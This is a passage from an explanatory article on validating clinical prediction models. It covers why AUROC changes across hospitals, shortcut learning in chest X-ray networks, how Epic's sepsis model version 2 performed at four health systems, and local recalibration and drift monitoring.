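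Collins and colleagues warn that the only published results for a proprietary model may be favourable ones from its developer. A hospital has the most power to prevent this before it signs a contract, when it can still insist on the right to test the model and publish whatever it finds.

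## Finding out why performance changed

A model's AUROC can be lower in an external test than the developer reported even if every predicted risk is still correct. It can also stay the same when the predictions have become wrong. A hospital needs to know which has happened, because the right response could be anything from doing nothing to rebuilding the model.

### How a correct model can score lower

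Suppose a model gives every patient in a low-risk group a 5% risk and every patient in a high-risk group a 40% risk. Both risks are exactly right at two hospitals. The hospitals differ only in case mix, with 20% of patients in the high-risk group at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. Each hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the high-risk group | 80 of 200 | 320 of 800 |
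| Events in the low-risk group | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 |
| Patients with the event | 120 | 330 |
| Patients without it | 880 | 670 |
| Pairs to compare | 105,600 | 221,100 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 60,800 | 60,800 |
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Tied pairs | 40,000 | 155,500 |

The tester pairs every patient who had the event with every patient who did not. The model ranks a pair correctly if the patient with the event was in the high-risk group and the other in the low-risk group. That gives 80 × 760 correct pairs at hospital A and 320 × 190 at hospital B, which happen to be the same number. A tie, where both patients are in the same group, counts as half:

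AUROC at A = (60,800 + 40,000/2) / 105,600 = 0.77

AUROC at B = (60,800 + 155,500/2) / 221,100 = 0.63

All of hospital B's additional 115,500 pairs are ties, because most of its patients are in one group and the model gives them all the same score.

Recalibrating the model would not help hospital B, because the predicted risks there are already accurate. The lower AUROC still matters, because the model is less useful there. If clinicians treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, 800 of every 1,000 patients at hospital A avoid treatment, but only 200 of every 1,000 do at hospital B.

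If the model flags the high-risk group, sensitivity rises from 67% at A to 97% at B and specificity falls from 86% to 28%, while PPV stays at 40%. A pure change in prevalence would instead change PPV and leave sensitivity and specificity the same.

In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated the effect for a model with one continuous predictor. When the predictor varied three quarters as much among the new patients, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although the predictor's true effect had not changed. In another simulation, the predictor varied one and a half times as much but had two thirds of its original effect. The two changes cancelled out, so AUROC stayed at 0.92 even though the predicted risks were too extreme.

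They distinguish the two situations by calculating an expected AUROC. The tester applies the model to the new patients and simulates an outcome for each one, using the predicted risk as the probability of the event. The tester then calculates an AUROC from the predictions and simulated outcomes, repeats the simulation at least 100 times, and averages the results. This average is the AUROC the model would have among these patients if its predicted risks were right. For hospital B it would be 0.63, the same as the observed value, so case mix explains the whole drop. In the simulation where AUROC stayed at 0.92, the expected value was 0.96.

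A further benchmark comes from refitting the model's coefficients to the new patients, which shows roughly how well the same predictors could do there. Nieboer and colleagues applied both benchmarks to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the development data and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies, three of which appear here:

| Study | Observed AUROC | Expected if the risks were right | After refitting |
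|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the patients were more alike and the model did about as well as could be expected. In HIT II, the patients differed so much in predicted risk that a correct model should have reached an AUROC of 0.77, and the model fell short of that even though its AUROC was only 0.02 lower than in development. Refitting removes about half of the shortfall, which suggests that the model gives the predictors the wrong relative weights. The rest remains because the predictors as a group are less informative there than the model implies. In APOE, the predictors are more informative than the model implies, so its predicted risks are probably not extreme enough, despite the excellent AUROC.

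### Overfitting, chance and real changes

A model's score can drop at a new hospital without any distribution shift. An overfitted model has learned quirks of its development patients that no other patients share, even at the same hospital. *Developing clinical prediction models* notes that this matters most when samples are small and models are complex. Leakage between the development and test sets, such as X-rays of one patient in both, also inflates the original score. In either case, the score should also fall on new patients from the development hospital, so testing the model there can separate these causes from a difference between hospitals. A tester with access to the original records can also repeat the internal validation properly. If that lowers the developer's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.78, and the AUROC at the new hospital was 0.77, only 0.01 of the drop remains to be explained. Neither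 check would detect leakage through an input, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model.

The next step is to check whether the change could be due to chance, and a confidence interval for the difference is more informative than a significance test. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it at Indiana University, where only 39 of 3,807 images showed pneumonia. AUROC was 0.750 on held-out NIH images and 0.725 at Indiana, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining the two published confidence intervals gives a 95% interval for the change from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.06. The results are therefore consistent with either a stable model or one that lost nearly half of its advantage over random guessing.

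If the drop is real, the cause may be a change in measurement. The clearest evidence is a sudden change in one variable on a particular date, such as the day a hospital switched software, while patients' other characteristics stay the same. A comparison between two hospitals has no such date to look for. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that comparing the distributions of predictors or outcomes can't by itself identify the source of a measurement error. Higher creatinine values, for example, might come from worse kidney function or from a different laboratory method. Measuring the same blood samples with both methods would show whether the method explains the difference. Outcomes need the same scrutiny, because two hospitals may have labelled identical patients differently.

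Calibration can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcome that AUROC misses. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a recent example, in a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. AUROC was 0.708 in the development data and 0.718 among 100 new patients, so the model seemed to rank patients about as well as before. But the calibration intercept was −1.04, so the actual odds were about a third of the predicted odds, and a patient given a 50% risk had an actual risk of about 26%. An unmeasured risk factor could cause this, but so could a stricter definition of the outcome, which would be a change in measurement, and calibration alone can't distinguish the two.

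### Shortcuts

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass every check on the development hospital's patients, because the shortcut does predict the outcome there. Zech and colleagues found one in data pooled from NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH, so a network could predict a lot about a patient's risk just by recognising the hospital. A network they trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right made the hospital easy to identify, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

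Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The pneumonia network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the same images and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

That drop of 0.116 is well beyond chance, but it exaggerates how much worse the network became. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both lower than its score at Indiana. Most of the apparent loss therefore comes from the pooled test, where the network could raise its score by telling two hospitals apart. The hospitals also labelled images differently. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two used.

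Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets to test whether the network exploited differences in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals. Each dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
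| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored higher on held-out images when the hospital was more predictive of the outcome. On images from Indiana, it scored lower after training on any of the unbalanced datasets than after training on the balanced one. The intervals for Indiana are about ±0.09, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The rise in the held-out score is clear, and it is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on a held-out test.

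The problem can also affect a model developed at one hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia rates differed between the two. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

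The early covid-19 models could use an even stronger shortcut. Developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and the negative ones came from NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images, where both classes came from the same region, also did badly on the first dataset.

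DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so the networks' complexity did not explain it. The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because the published images showed more obvious disease than those from Valencia, where the labels came from a laboratory test. The gap remained when they counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19.

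The most direct evidence came from swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of covid-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This shows that the networks used the markers, though a single pair of images can't show how much of the overall accuracy depended on them.

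External testing can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken about as well on the external images as on the internal ones. If covid-19 was more common in men at both places, a network that detects sex would score well at both without detecting disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital yet miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

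Testers can sometimes check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspicious feature, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, the feature is available as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated. The method finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

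### Comparing the development and validation patients

*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes that testers measure how much the new patients differ from those used to develop the model before interpreting its score. Riley and colleagues (2024) repeat this advice in their guidance.

The tester first pools the two groups of patients and fits a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts each patient's group from the original model's predictors and the outcome. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, the groups are nearly indistinguishable. The tester also compares the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor, which is the predicted risk converted to log-odds, between the groups. A higher mean suggests sicker patients, and a wider spread usually makes patients easier to rank by risk.

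Next, the tester measures AUROC, the calibration slope and the calibration intercept in the new group. The intercept is zero if the predicted risks are right on average and negative if they are too high. Finally, the tester interprets these results in light of how different the patients were.

Debray and colleagues, for example, developed a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. They developed it on 1,295 primary care patients and tested it on three other groups.

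| Patients | Membership AUROC | Patients with a clot | Model's AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | – | 22% | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 1, primary care | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Group 2, primary care | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Group 3, hospital | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

Group 1 closely resembled the development patients, so its results are little evidence of how the model would perform in different patients. Clots were nevertheless rarer than the model predicted, which must be due to something outside the predictors. Clots were rarer still in group 2, but the model predicted lower risks there from the patients' characteristics, so its calibration intercept stayed near zero. It also ranked these less familiar patients better than the development patients, which is stronger evidence that it works elsewhere. The model ranked patients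 in group 3 better still, but the actual odds of a clot were nearly twice the predicted odds. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacks a predictor that matters in hospital patients.

The comparison also shows why testers shouldn't rely on individual coefficients. Refitting the model in group 2 changed the coefficient for oral contraceptives from 0.76 to −7.02. The new coefficient had a standard error of 58.62 because almost nobody in that group used oral contraceptives.

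The procedure has several limitations. A slope below 1 usually indicates overfitting, but weaker predictor effects at the new site also produce it. The membership model can't detect differences in variables it leaves out, including any that nobody recorded. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add that a linear membership model learns what separates two datasets, and in their simulations it sometimes rated patients who were far from the development data as similar to it.

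The spread of the linear predictor can also mislead. In the two-hospital example, its standard deviation is 1.02 at both hospitals, because a 20/80 split varies as much as an 80/20 split. Someone who compared only the spread would expect the same AUROC at both. The membership model would distinguish the two hospitals' patients with an AUROC of 0.80, and the expected AUROC would give the size of the drop.

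Independent testers often can't get the development records needed for the membership model, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish at least the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor.

### Dividing a change between inputs and relation

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for estimating how much of a performance drop comes from each kind of shift. The method works with any loss that is calculated for each patient and then averaged. This includes the Brier score but not AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

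Let P be the development data, Q the new data and ℓ the loss. R_P(x) is the average loss among development patients with inputs x, and R_Q(x) is the same for new patients. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places, so the method constructs a shared population S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. In terms of the densities of the inputs,

s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

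The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is the change in performance when the patients shift from the development mix to the shared mix and the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The second is the change when the patient mix stays shared but the old relation is replaced by the new one. The third is the change when the patients then shift to the new site's mix under the new relation, so it is large if the model does badly on patients who were rare or absent in development.

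In the two-hospital example, the Brier score is 0.086 at hospital A and 0.202 at hospital B. In the shared population, which is half high-risk and half low-risk, it is 0.144. The decomposition splits the 0.116 increase into 0.058 + 0 + 0.058, correctly attributing all of it to the inputs.

In practice, the tester estimates the terms as follows:

1. Calculate the average loss on held-out development patients and on the new patients.
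2. Train a classifier to estimate, from the inputs alone, the probability π that a patient came from the new site.
3. If the two samples are the same size, weight each development patient by π and each new patient by 1 − π. Samples of different sizes need an adjustment.
4. Calculate the weighted average loss in each sample, which estimates how the model would do in the shared population under the old relation and under the new one.
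5. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

The weights favour patients whom the classifier finds hard to place, because those are the patients who could have come from either site.

This method depends on how much the two hospitals' patients overlap. If hospital A had no high-risk patients, the shared population would include only low-risk ones, and any error in hospital B's high-risk group would be counted in the last term. Nobody could tell whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed for high-risk patients, because hospital A would have none to compare. X-rays can pose nearly the same problem. A network can tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly, so almost every image could plausibly have come from only one of the two places. Cai and colleagues allow the tester to use a summary of the inputs instead, such as a network's internal features, but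 the result then depends on the summary. They compared two networks that classify satellite images, one of which had been trained to represent old and new images similarly. For that network, less of the performance loss was attributed to changes in the inputs and more to changes in the relation, but it was no more accurate on the new images.

Even with good overlap, the terms don't separate the causes completely. Suppose 60% of high-risk patients at hospital B have the event, while the model still predicts 40%. This raises hospital B's Brier score by 0.032, but the middle term includes only 0.020 of that increase. The other 0.012 goes into the closing term, because high-risk patients are more common at hospital B than in the shared population. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the way the method divides the effect is partly arbitrary.

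The method also can't show why a relation changed. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. Accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a changed relation, even though the difference was in education, which the model didn't have as an input. A new laboratory method or a new definition of the outcome could also appear as a changed relation.

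### Matching new patients to the development population

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether the model would have done as well as before if the new hospital had treated the same kinds of patients. They weight each new patient by

w(x) = similarity to the development data / similarity to the new data

and recalculate the score. In the two-hospital example, where the proportions of each group can stand in for similarity, a high-risk patient at hospital B gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a low-risk patient gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weighted AUROC is 0.77 again, which shows that the model itself has not become worse.

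If the gap closes after matching, differences between the patients probably caused it. If it remains, the model may be overfitted, or the relation between patient characteristics and outcomes may have changed. In the Dutch heart valve study, the gap persisted at hospital 5. Mortality there was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. The researchers infer that patients with the same recorded characteristics may have had different risks at hospital 5. That is plausible, but fewer deaths would normally lower, and so improve, the study's Brier score, so the difference in mortality can't by itself explain why the model did worse.

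Matching uses only the predictors, so it can't correct for a changed relation between the predictors and the outcome or identify its cause. It also works only if the new hospital has enough of every kind of patient in the development data, because weighting can't replace patients who aren't there. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by using a shared population that leaves such patients out, but no hospital actually treats that population.

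For a hospital that wants to adopt the model, Azizmalayeri and colleagues keep the new patients as they are and divide them into familiar and unfamiliar groups. A patient counts as unfamiliar if their record is more unusual than 90% of the development records. The Brier score was markedly worse for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. The error at hospital 4 rose gradually as patients became less familiar, then jumped in the most unusual tenth.

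The Brier score has the same weakness as AUROC. It more than doubled between hospitals A and B in the two-group example, even though every risk was right, because outcomes are harder to predict at a 40% risk than at 5%. The model may therefore score worse on unfamiliar heart patients because they are sicker, rather than because its predictions are wrong. A tester can check this by calculating the Brier score expected from correct predictions, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the patients' predicted risks p. Only a score above that average suggests that the predictions are wrong.

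### Choosing a remedy

| Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|
| Overfitting or leakage | Correct the reported score, remove the leak, and rebuild with more patients or a simpler model |
| Chance | Test more patients before changing anything |
| Different case mix, correct risks | Leave the predictions alone and check whether they still help with decisions |
| More of the patients the model already found difficult | Refit the model with extra weight on similar development patients |
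| Patients who were rare or absent in development | Collect data on them, and withhold predictions for them until then |
| Changed measurement | Convert the inputs or repair the data feed |
| Risks too high or too low throughout | Recalibrate |
| Different effects of particular predictors | Re-estimate them on local data, or add a missing predictor |
| Shortcut | Remove the feature, collect data in which it doesn't track the outcome, and rebuild |

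Cai and colleagues' census experiments show how much the right remedy can help. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without the need to collect enough data in Maryland to train a new model. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate in the general population. The decomposition pointed to unfamiliar inputs, and a model trained on people of all ages reached 73%. When young people were merely over-represented in the training data, the decomposition pointed to familiar but difficult cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers had created these shifts, so they knew which remedy should work. A hospital with several changes at once would have less reason to trust a single explanation for a drop in performance.

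Shortcuts are the hardest to repair. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. If the additional images come from the same sources, they contain the same markers. Recalibration can match the average predicted risk to the new hospital's, but the model would still be relying on the marker instead of the lungs.

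## Checking a model locally before and after deployment

Even all the published tests of a model may not show a hospital how well the model will work on its own patients next year. For this reason, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues proposed in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) that every hospital test a model on its own data before using it and repeat the test for as long as the model stays in use. They call this recurring local validation.

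### The argument for testing at every site

Researchers originally meant external validation as an intermediate step before studies of whether a model improves care. Few teams do those later studies, so external validation has become the final test by default. Youssef and colleagues consider it a poor final test because a good AUROC doesn't show that patients would benefit. The benefit depends on what staff do with the predictions.

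Youssef and colleagues also doubt that every model should work everywhere. Some models use what they call operational inputs, which are data about the delivery of care, such as the number of times nurses measured a patient's blood pressure today. That number partly reflects the hospital's practices, while the blood pressure itself reflects the patient's body. A model that uses operational inputs therefore learns one hospital's practices as well as medical patterns. Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

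In their scheme, the hospital first runs the model on historical records. It then runs a silent trial, tunes the model on the data from that trial and switches it on. It repeats the test at intervals and updates the model when performance drops. Technology companies already manage their models this way and call it machine learning operations. A longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023), adds that even a little local data can help. It cites a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to covid-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic.

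The proposal is less radical than its title. A test at a hospital that supplied no development data is already an external validation. In the preprint, Youssef and colleagues accept that such tests build confidence in how a model performs in a well-defined population, but they reject generalizing from a few hospitals to all the others. They point to Epic, which answered criticism of its first sepsis model by offering to tune the next one to each hospital.

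### Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at four health systems

The four-system study by Wong and colleagues is the largest test of version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each health system tuned the model on its own past inpatients before switching it on, and the researchers then tested it on 227,091 encounters from the following months. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and ignored any score after a patient met those criteria. To compare the systems fairly, they looked for the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

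| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had told the researchers that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at its own three test sites, slightly below the 0.84 to 0.88 in other accounts. One of the four systems fell just below Epic's range and two exceeded it, so this time the developer's figure was a fair guide to the AUROC.

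The exclusions make the sensitivity look better than it was. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count. Patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, without a blood count, had no usable score, so the researchers left them out. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of them were presumably so ill on arrival that their doctors needed no alert, but the 60% figure still overstates the share of a hospital's sepsis cases that the model catches.

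Version 1 ran silently on the same encounters, and version 2 outperformed it at every system and every threshold. Version 1's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also did well when the researchers counted scores only up to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body fluid culture, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Most of version 2's alerts are still false. Staff who responded to every alert would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

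### What the study shows about tuning

The study cannot show whether local tuning caused the improvement. All four systems tuned the model, so there is no untuned version 2 to compare it with, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Epic's other changes could explain the improvement instead. At the three Tufts hospitals, the untuned model had a patient-level AUROC of 0.86, well inside the range for the tuned systems, which suggests that a good AUROC may not require tuning. This is weak evidence, because the comparison is indirect and Tuttle and colleagues chose their scores differently.

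The study shows that tuning left large differences between hospitals. AUROCs differed by up to 0.10, and alerts in Oregon were correct twice as often as alerts in Michigan. A hospital that buys a tunable model still needs to test the tuned version.

The comparison with version 1 may also make version 2 look better than it is, because staff saw only version 2's alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders are part of what defines a sepsis case. The alert would then have helped create the label used to count it as correct. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that staff had previously worked with version 1's alerts. Both facts are reassuring, but the rate could stay the same even if different patients received the label. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently,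 but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

A direct test of tuning would run a tuned and an untuned copy of version 2 on the same patients. The copies could run silently, and the difference between their results would be the effect of tuning at that hospital.

### Why tests at other hospitals still matter

A local test measures one model at one hospital, usually after the hospital has installed the software and connected it to its records. A hospital choosing among five models would have to repeat this work for each one. Results from other hospitals can shorten the list beforehand by showing which models have kept their performance in many places.

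Comparing hospitals can also help explain where a model works. Version 2 did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worst at the two systems that contributed only a large specialist centre. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than infections they develop on the ward. Four systems are too few to establish this, but no one could have seen the pattern at a single hospital. They are also too few to predict performance at a fifth system well. The method used earlier for nine hospitals gives an interval from 0.71 to above 1, the highest possible AUROC.

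Small hospitals also see too few cases to check a model quickly. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. MetroHealth saw 200 sepsis cases in about six weeks. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year, 2% of them with sepsis, would need two years, and by then its patients or software might have changed.

Subgroups are small even at large hospitals. Michigan's data included only 32 sepsis cases in Asian patients, enough to estimate an AUROC to within about 0.09. The four systems together had 198, which would narrow the margin to about 0.04 if the model performed equally well at all of them. A single site often can't assess fairness robustly, although Youssef and colleagues list it among the things local validation can assess that way.

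For hospitals that lack data, they recommend a pilot phase rather than relying on tests from a similar hospital. They argue that researchers have no validated measure of similarity, and that two hospitals with the same kinds of patients may still have different equipment and routines. A pilot is sensible, but at a small hospital it produces a noisy result, which is easier to interpret alongside results from elsewhere.

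Suppose tests at many other hospitals average an AUROC of 0.80, and true performance varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.055, the average in the heart registry. The small hospital tests the model on 2,500 patients, 50 of whom have the event, and gets 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.04. It can weight each source of evidence by the inverse of its variance:

(0.80/0.055² + 0.70/0.04²) / (1/0.055² + 1/0.04²) = 0.73

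The 95% range is about 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 from the local test alone. The local result makes up about two thirds of the estimate, and its share would grow with more cases. Using the other hospitals' average as a starting point only makes sense if those hospitals are similar enough to the small one.

### Running a silent trial

The silent trial comes after a test on historical records because live data can expose faults that the historical test misses. For example, a laboratory result may be timestamped when the nurse drew the blood, even though it reached the record two hours later. A historical test would let the model use that result before it was available. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* notes that historical tests can't show whether a model's inputs are available at the point of care. Most articles in the collection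 it introduces did not reach a silent trial.

A simple check is to rerun the model later on the same patients' stored records and compare the new scores with the original ones. If they differ, some inputs arrived late, went missing or changed afterwards. The hospital can fix such faults before they affect anyone.

The silent trial also provides outcomes that the model's alerts haven't influenced. These data are worth keeping as a baseline because the hospital will not easily get them again. But the trial can't show whether staff will trust the alerts or act on them, so it can't by itself establish that a model is useful.

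### Choosing a threshold

The four-system study shows that a shared threshold can work badly. If all four systems had used a threshold of 30, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, while Emory and MetroHealth would have caught more. Even with local tuning, a score of 30 probably doesn't mean the same thing everywhere.

Setting the same sensitivity everywhere also causes problems, because some hospitals have to flag a much larger share of encounters to reach it. To catch 60% of the remaining sepsis cases, Michigan would have to flag about 19% of encounters and MetroHealth only about 5%. Nurses might manage the workload at MetroHealth but start to ignore the alerts at Michigan. A hospital therefore needs to look at sensitivity, PPV and the number of alerts per shift together, and decide what it would give up to catch one more case.

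It should choose the threshold using the historical data and then measure that threshold's performance on new patients in the silent trial. Muting repeated alerts can reduce the workload. In the four-system study, simulated muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low.

### Recalibrating the predicted risks

If a model ranks patients well but its risks are too high or too low, the hospital can often correct the risks without rebuilding the model. The easiest case is a pure change in prevalence. Suppose 10% of patients had the outcome where the developer built the model, 5% have it at the new hospital, and nothing else differs. The hospital multiplies each patient's odds by the ratio of the prevalence odds:

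(0.05/0.95) / (0.10/0.90) = 0.474

A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying the odds by 0.474 gives 0.118, which converts back to a risk of 0.118/1.118, or 10.6%. The same adjustment lowers a predicted risk of 80% to 65%. Doctors who treat patients whose risk is at least 20% should therefore treat only those for whom the original model predicted at least 35%.

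This shortcut can do harm if something besides prevalence has changed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries in people with chest pain. In the development data, from 18 centres in Europe and America, 31% of patients had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck it was 44%, so the prevalence formula would multiply everyone's odds by 1.75. But the model already badly overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, so the correction would have made its predictions worse. The patients there evidently had inputs the model associated with high risk, which raised its predictions by more than the prevalence had risen.

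It is safer to estimate the correction from local outcomes. The tester fits

log-odds of the new risk = a + b × log-odds of the old risk

to local patients. Holding b at 1 and estimating only a shifts all the risks up or down, and the prevalence example is the special case where a is ln(0.474), or −0.75. Estimating b as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. In Innsbruck, the calibration slope was 0.63, so the predictions were too extreme as well as too high.

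Refitting every coefficient is the most flexible option, and it improved the Innsbruck model's calibration. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with the intercept and refitting the whole model only when the local sample is relatively large. With 50 events at a prevalence of 5%, chance alone can move the ratio of observed to expected events by about 30% in either direction. A hospital with a sample of that size could correct predicted risks that are double what they should be, but it would be unwise to adjust for an apparent 20% overestimate.

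### Monitoring for drift

A model's performance in a silent trial may not last. Van Calster and colleagues wrote in 2023 that every prediction model has an implicit expiry date. EuroSCORE, for example, increasingly overestimated deaths after heart surgery. European fertility clinics now transfer fewer embryos per treatment and have become better at freezing them, which may alter the calibration of models that predict a live birth. But age alone doesn't ruin a model, since Sepsis Watch was about five years old when it did well in Ohio.

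According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, because few organisations fund re-evaluation and even fewer require it.

A control chart, which factories have long used to watch production lines, can separate a real change from monthly noise. If the model's risks are right, the expected number of events in a month is the sum of the patients' predicted risks p, and the hospital can set limits at

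Σp ± 3·√(Σp(1 − p))

Suppose 2,000 patients a month each have a predicted risk of 5%. The hospital expects 100 events, with limits of about 71 and 129. A month outside the limits warrants investigation, because chance alone would produce one about once in 370 months.

The chart is slow to detect smaller changes. If the true risk falls to 4%, a typical month has 80 events, and the chart signals in only about one month in seven. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects such a change much sooner because it adds up the monthly shortfalls, after subtracting a small allowance for chance from each. In this example, the average shortfall over three months is 60 events, while three standard deviations for a three-month total is 51.

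Using more charts also produces more false alarms. A hospital that watches 20 measures every month can expect about two every three years. A small hospital is more likely to miss a real error. If it expects 10 events a month, the limits are about 1 and 19, and the model could predict nearly twice the true number of events without raising an alarm in most months. Such a hospital would do better to review its results once a year or pool them with those of similar hospitals.

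### Waiting for the outcomes

A chart of outcomes lags behind the model's predictions because the hospital must wait until the outcomes are known. That takes a month for a model of death within 30 days, and five years for the five-year survival predictions of PREDICT.

Checking a model before all the outcomes are known can mislead a hospital. At Michigan, patients with sepsis stayed a median of 7.5 days and the others 0.7 days. If a hospital assigns its sepsis labels at discharge, last week's discharges will include most of the patients without sepsis who arrived that week but fewer than half of those with it. The model would then seem to raise more false alarms than usual. The hospital can avoid this by grouping patients by admission date and waiting until nearly all of them have been discharged.

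While a hospital waits for patient outcomes, it can chart measures that don't depend on them, such as the average predicted risk, the number of alerts, and the share of patients with a missing blood test. A sudden jump in one of these often points to a software fault, which the hospital can fix within days. A gradual rise in alerts is harder to interpret until the outcomes arrive. These charts also won't show a change in risk that leaves the model's inputs unchanged.

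### When a useful alert looks wrong

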